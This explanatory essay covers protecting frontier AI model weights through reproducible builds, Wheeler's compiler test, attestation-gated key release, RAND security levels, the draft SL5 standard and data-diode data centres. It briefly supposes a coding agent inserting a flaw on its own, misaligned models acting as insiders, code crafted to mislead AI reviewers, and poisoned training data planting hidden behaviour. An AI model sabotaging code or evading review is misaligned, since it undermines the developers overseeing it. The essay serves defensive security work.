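In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a subverted compiler. When it compiled the program that checks passwords, it added a secret password. When it compiled its own source code, it put both hidden changes into the new compiler. Thompson could then delete the changes from the compiler's source. Nobody reading the source of either program would find anything wrong, and rebuilding the compiler from clean source would not remove the changes, because the subverted compiler would insert them again.

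The attacker behind the xz backdoor of 2024 had earned an insider's access. xz is a compression library found on most Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan worked on it for more than two years and gained the right to publish releases. Two of those releases contained hidden code that could let the holder of a particular key run commands on some Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the code in March 2024 while investigating why remote logins were taking about half a second too long. Linux distributions withdrew the releases before most servers had installed them.

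The source code of Thompson's compiler was clean, so a proof about it would not have exposed the backdoor. An attempt to verify the exact binary on the machine would have failed, because a program with a secret password does not meet its specification. For xz, the choice of property would also have mattered, because a no-crash theorem, like those Claude proved for open-source libraries, might well have held with the backdoor present. Ruling out the backdoor would also have required proving that the library changes nothing outside its own data.

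Reproducible builds make substitution easier to detect. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source and tools gets the same binary, bit for bit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that one party publish the binary for a confidential inference service and the others build it themselves and compare. Every stage has to be reproducible, including compiling the program, assembling the container and packaging the result. If that is impossible, the parties can use analysis tools to compare the binary with the source, though this seems likely to miss more.

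Comparing independent builds works only if everyone starts from reviewed source. Part of the xz backdoor was in the packages offered for download but not in the public source repository. Two people who built from the same package would have got the same compromised library. Comparing a build from the package with one from the repository could have revealed the difference.

Reproducible builds also don't expose Thompson's compiler if everyone uses it. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler proposed a remedy that needs a second, unrelated compiler. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its source code and T the unrelated compiler, and write A(s) for the program A produces from s. Compiling s with T gives a third compiler, B = T(s). If A is honest, A and B come from the same source and should translate every program identically, even though their own instructions differ. The test is therefore

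B(s) = A(s)

If A carries Thompson's hidden changes and T doesn't, the changes appear only on the right side, so the test fails. The test requires reproducible compilation and a T that nobody has subverted in the same way. Developers could also use the test to protect a proof checker, since a subverted compiler could make the checker accept false proofs.

AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, so an insider could be an employee who instructs a coding agent to add a flaw, or the agent itself. Most reviewers can't read everything agents produce, but with a proof they can concentrate on the specification, the assumptions and the build settings. The two-person rule should cover changes to all three, and two copies of one model shouldn't count as two people. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting frontier models,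 also warns that attackers may design code to mislead AI reviewers. Persuasive comments in such code would not affect whether a proof checker accepts a proof.

### Giving the key only to approved software

A developer with a verified binary still has to make sure that the data centre runs it. Confidential computing can tie the weights to that binary. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design works roughly as follows:

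1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key and puts the encrypted file in ordinary storage. A key management service encrypts the data key in turn, using another key that never leaves the service.
2. Engineers build the program that will run the model and compute its measurement, a short fingerprint of its files. They add the measurement to the service's list of approved programs.
3. The host machine starts the program in an enclave, the protected memory that confidential computing provides. The enclave can communicate only through a tunnel that the host provides.
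4. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs an attestation document containing the program's measurement and the public key.
5. The key service checks the signature and the measurement. If both are acceptable, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the enclave's public key and sends it back. The host relays the message but cannot read it.
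6. The enclave decrypts the weights and runs the model.

A user can check the same document before sending a prompt that only the enclave can decrypt. NVIDIA says its confidential containers also release model keys only after attestation.

An insider who replaces the program with one that uploads the weights also changes the measurement, so the key service refuses the request. In short:

release the key ⇔ the signature is valid and the measurement is on the approved list

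Whoever can edit the approved list therefore controls the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a thief who takes over the developer's administrator account with a cloud provider. If the provider's key service holds the key, the thief can gain access to it by editing a policy. A developer can instead run the service on its own machine, but then has to build it securely. The service can also run inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves protected memory. Developers must also remove old programs from the list, or an attacker could run a retired version with a known flaw and obtain the key.

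Attestation identifies a program but doesn't establish that it is safe. According to ACM Queue, attestation must also account for every part of the trusted computing base. A proof can provide the missing assurance of safety if it is about the exact file on the approved list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect that one well-designed enclave program could run many different models and might rarely change, so the design suits formal verification quite well. But an enclave often contains Linux, a language interpreter and libraries such as PyTorch, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights. The two companies advise starting from an empty image and adding only what the program needs.

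The protection also has to extend to the accelerator. Some chips, including NVIDIA's H100, can decrypt data in their own protected memory, and VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform extends confidential computing across a whole rack. Support elsewhere is uneven, and Jang wrote in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's TPUs did not yet have confidential computing. This matters to developers that use several kinds of chip because, as Jang points out, the weights are only as safe as the least secure chip.

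### People who can touch the machine

Confidential computing is much weaker against an insider with physical access. In autumn 2025, researchers published two attacks that use a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. Battering RAM, whose device cost about $50, defeated protections from Intel and AMD on servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail worked on newer DDR5 servers with equipment costing less than $1,000 and recovered keys that the hardware uses for attestation.

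Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it had no plans for a fix. That limit is reasonable for a product that mainly protects customers from software on a shared machine, but it is a poor fit for frontier weights, which may be valuable enough for someone to bribe a technician.

Losing an attestation key is worse than losing the contents of one server's memory. A thief could use the key to sign an attestation document for a program that isn't in an enclave, and the key service would release the weights. Proving the key service correct wouldn't help, because the service would still be following its rule. The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key once someone notices the theft. Until then, the main defences are guards, locked racks and chips that erase their secrets when somebody tampers with them.

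### Five levels of security

RAND's 2024 report sorts defences by the attackers they can probably stop. Many people who work on AI security now use its five levels.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, basic access control |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Guarded data centres, monitoring of every copy of the weights |
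| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Narrow software interfaces to the weights, approval by several people |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in most standard operations | Confidential computing, hardware limits on the rate of output |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions, in their top-priority operations | Experts who search for unknown flaws in the software and hardware that protect the weights |

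RAND's 2024 report first includes insiders at security level 3 (SL3), alongside criminal groups, because both take about the same investment to stop. The higher levels cover government-backed insiders. The report describes its lists of measures as informational and says they are not a complete standard.

In the conference talk *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, Lisa Thiergart (2025) gave her own estimate that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, suggesting that few were close to the top of the scale. The estimate dates from May 2025, so it is old.

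### The draft SL5 standard

Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that includes security staff from the leading developers. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Its draft standard, dated March 2026 and published in May, assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

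In Thiergart and colleagues' design, model development takes place on a network with no outside connections. The weights stay in "weight enclaves", isolated subnetworks that each occupy a single building and are much larger than the enclaves in confidential computing. Hardware limits how much data can leave each enclave. This limit protects the weights only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Operators can reduce those outputs, for instance by deleting a model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answer.

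The rules for insiders are strict:

- Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at the higher ones.
- Only people at the top level may enter a protected area unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times.
- Operations on the weights need two approvals, at least one from a top-level custodian.
- Only tested and signed code may run near the weights, and nobody may write code interactively there.

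Thiergart and colleagues admit that private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough for this threat without government help. They also describe misaligned models as "a distinct form of insider threat", but this version has no measures specific to them.

The draft does not require formal verification. It comes closest when it suggests a defence against composition attacks, which combine individually authorised operations to leak data. For example, copying a block of memory and sending out a buffer may each be harmless, but together they could send out the weights. As one option, the draft suggests running only GPU kernels that somebody has verified not to leak data, individually or in combination. It does not specify whether this means a mathematical proof. A proof would be useful because testing every combination is impossible.

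### A data centre with one-way links

Formal methods are central to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026), which proposes SL5 buildings designed only to run trained models. The design divides the system into separate realms, connects them with one-way links called data diodes, and uses formally verified protocols for messages between realms. Each component has only the features it needs, and RAND wants formal methods used for components that require high assurance.

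A data diode is a link that physically allows data to flow in only one direction. In a common design, one side has a light source and the other has only a light sensor, so no software can send anything backwards. An insider who took over the receiving side could not use the link to send weights out. The sender also gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so it has to send extra copies or error-correcting data. If one message in 1,000 is lost at random, sending each message three times reduces the loss to one in a billion.

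Users still need answers, so some path out must exist. A proof would help most for the software on that path, and a simple protocol with a fixed format is far easier to verify than a serving engine. The proof could establish that only messages in the permitted format get through and that the total never exceeds a set limit, but the wording of an answer could still hide secrets.

Comer, of RAND, and Young make similar choices in their March 2026 presentation, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. They started from the losses they wanted to prevent and removed every feature the data centre could do without. Their design has fixed software, no networking, restricted deliveries and very few people on site. They argue that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

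These choices have considerable drawbacks. Limited connectivity rules out agents that browse the web or call outside services. Fixed software delays new features and security patches, so a flaw that gets through is likely to stay longer. Restricted physical access makes it harder to replace failed hardware. RAND accepts that these constraints limit the design's general use and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Emergency response seems an odd fit for Comer and Young's version, which allows delays and interruptions.

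### Can it be built now?

RAND says that such data centres "can be implemented today using proven technologies". In that sentence, "proven" presumably means established in practice. Fewer of the parts have mathematical proofs:

| Part of the data centre | Closest existing proof | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Separating programs on a host | seL4 | Several cores, timing, devices that write to memory |
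| Separating virtual machines | Nitro Isolation Engine | GPUs and other PCI devices |
| Firmware for confidential virtual machines | Research proof about Arm's firmware | Later versions and physical attacks |
| Messages between realms | Signal's protocol, down to machine code | A new protocol needs its own proof |
| Serving engine | Vosti | More than one GPU, correctness of the answers |
| GPU drivers and firmware | Only much simpler drivers | Nearly everything |

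The missing proofs matter less in this design than in an ordinary cloud. If an attacker takes over the serving engine, the diodes still carry data in only one direction and the hardware still limits how much can leave. RAND can therefore reserve its strongest proofs for a few small components at the edges. The xz backdoor and Thompson's compiler suggest that those proofs should cover the exact binaries. Such proofs are realistic for small components, since seL4 has had one on 64-bit RISC-V for years, which microkerneldude announced in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*.

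A first version is probably feasible with today's parts, but a completely verified one is not. RAND recommends starting on detailed design and prototypes, which suggests that a working building is some way off. Thiergart and colleagues are less optimistic about hardware, saying that current accelerators fall short of SL5 and that the missing security features take years to develop. Isolating the whole building can partly make up for this, because an attacker has to reach a chip to attack its memory. Isolation doesn't stop a trusted technician, so the two-person rule has to do that.

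Cost and coordination may be larger obstacles than proof. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a US national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings.

### Why training fits less well

RAND's design depends on software that seldom changes, but researchers change training code all the time. If a team makes 100 changes a day and two people each spend half an hour reviewing every change, review alone takes 100 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than twelve people. AI agents could repair many of the proofs, but experiments often change the specification too, and people would still have to approve each new specification.

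The draft SL5 standard deals with part of this by running research experiments outside the weight enclaves, in confined machines with few privileges. Training has to stay inside the enclaves and use tested, signed code. Each enclave occupies one building, so large transfers between sites in a distributed training run would have to go on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues mention exchanging gradients this way once a day, but call the idea speculative. They acknowledge that distributed training may be infeasible under their rules.

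Training also needs large amounts of outside data. A diode can let data in without letting anything out, but it can't detect text written to corrupt the model. The draft requires screening but says that no method is reliable against sophisticated attackers.

Developers could instead verify a fixed boundary, so that the training code inside it could change without a new proof. This would help keep the weights inside, but it would not protect the training run from sabotage. An engineer could slip a harmful change into the training code, or plant examples that give the model a hidden behaviour, without crossing the boundary. Developers would still need code review and data checks to catch that.

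The boundary would also do little to protect the ideas behind a model. According to a 2026 RAND report, algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that drive AI progress, are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise. Thiergart said in her talk that such a secret may be only a couple of lines of code. A researcher could memorise that and walk out with it.
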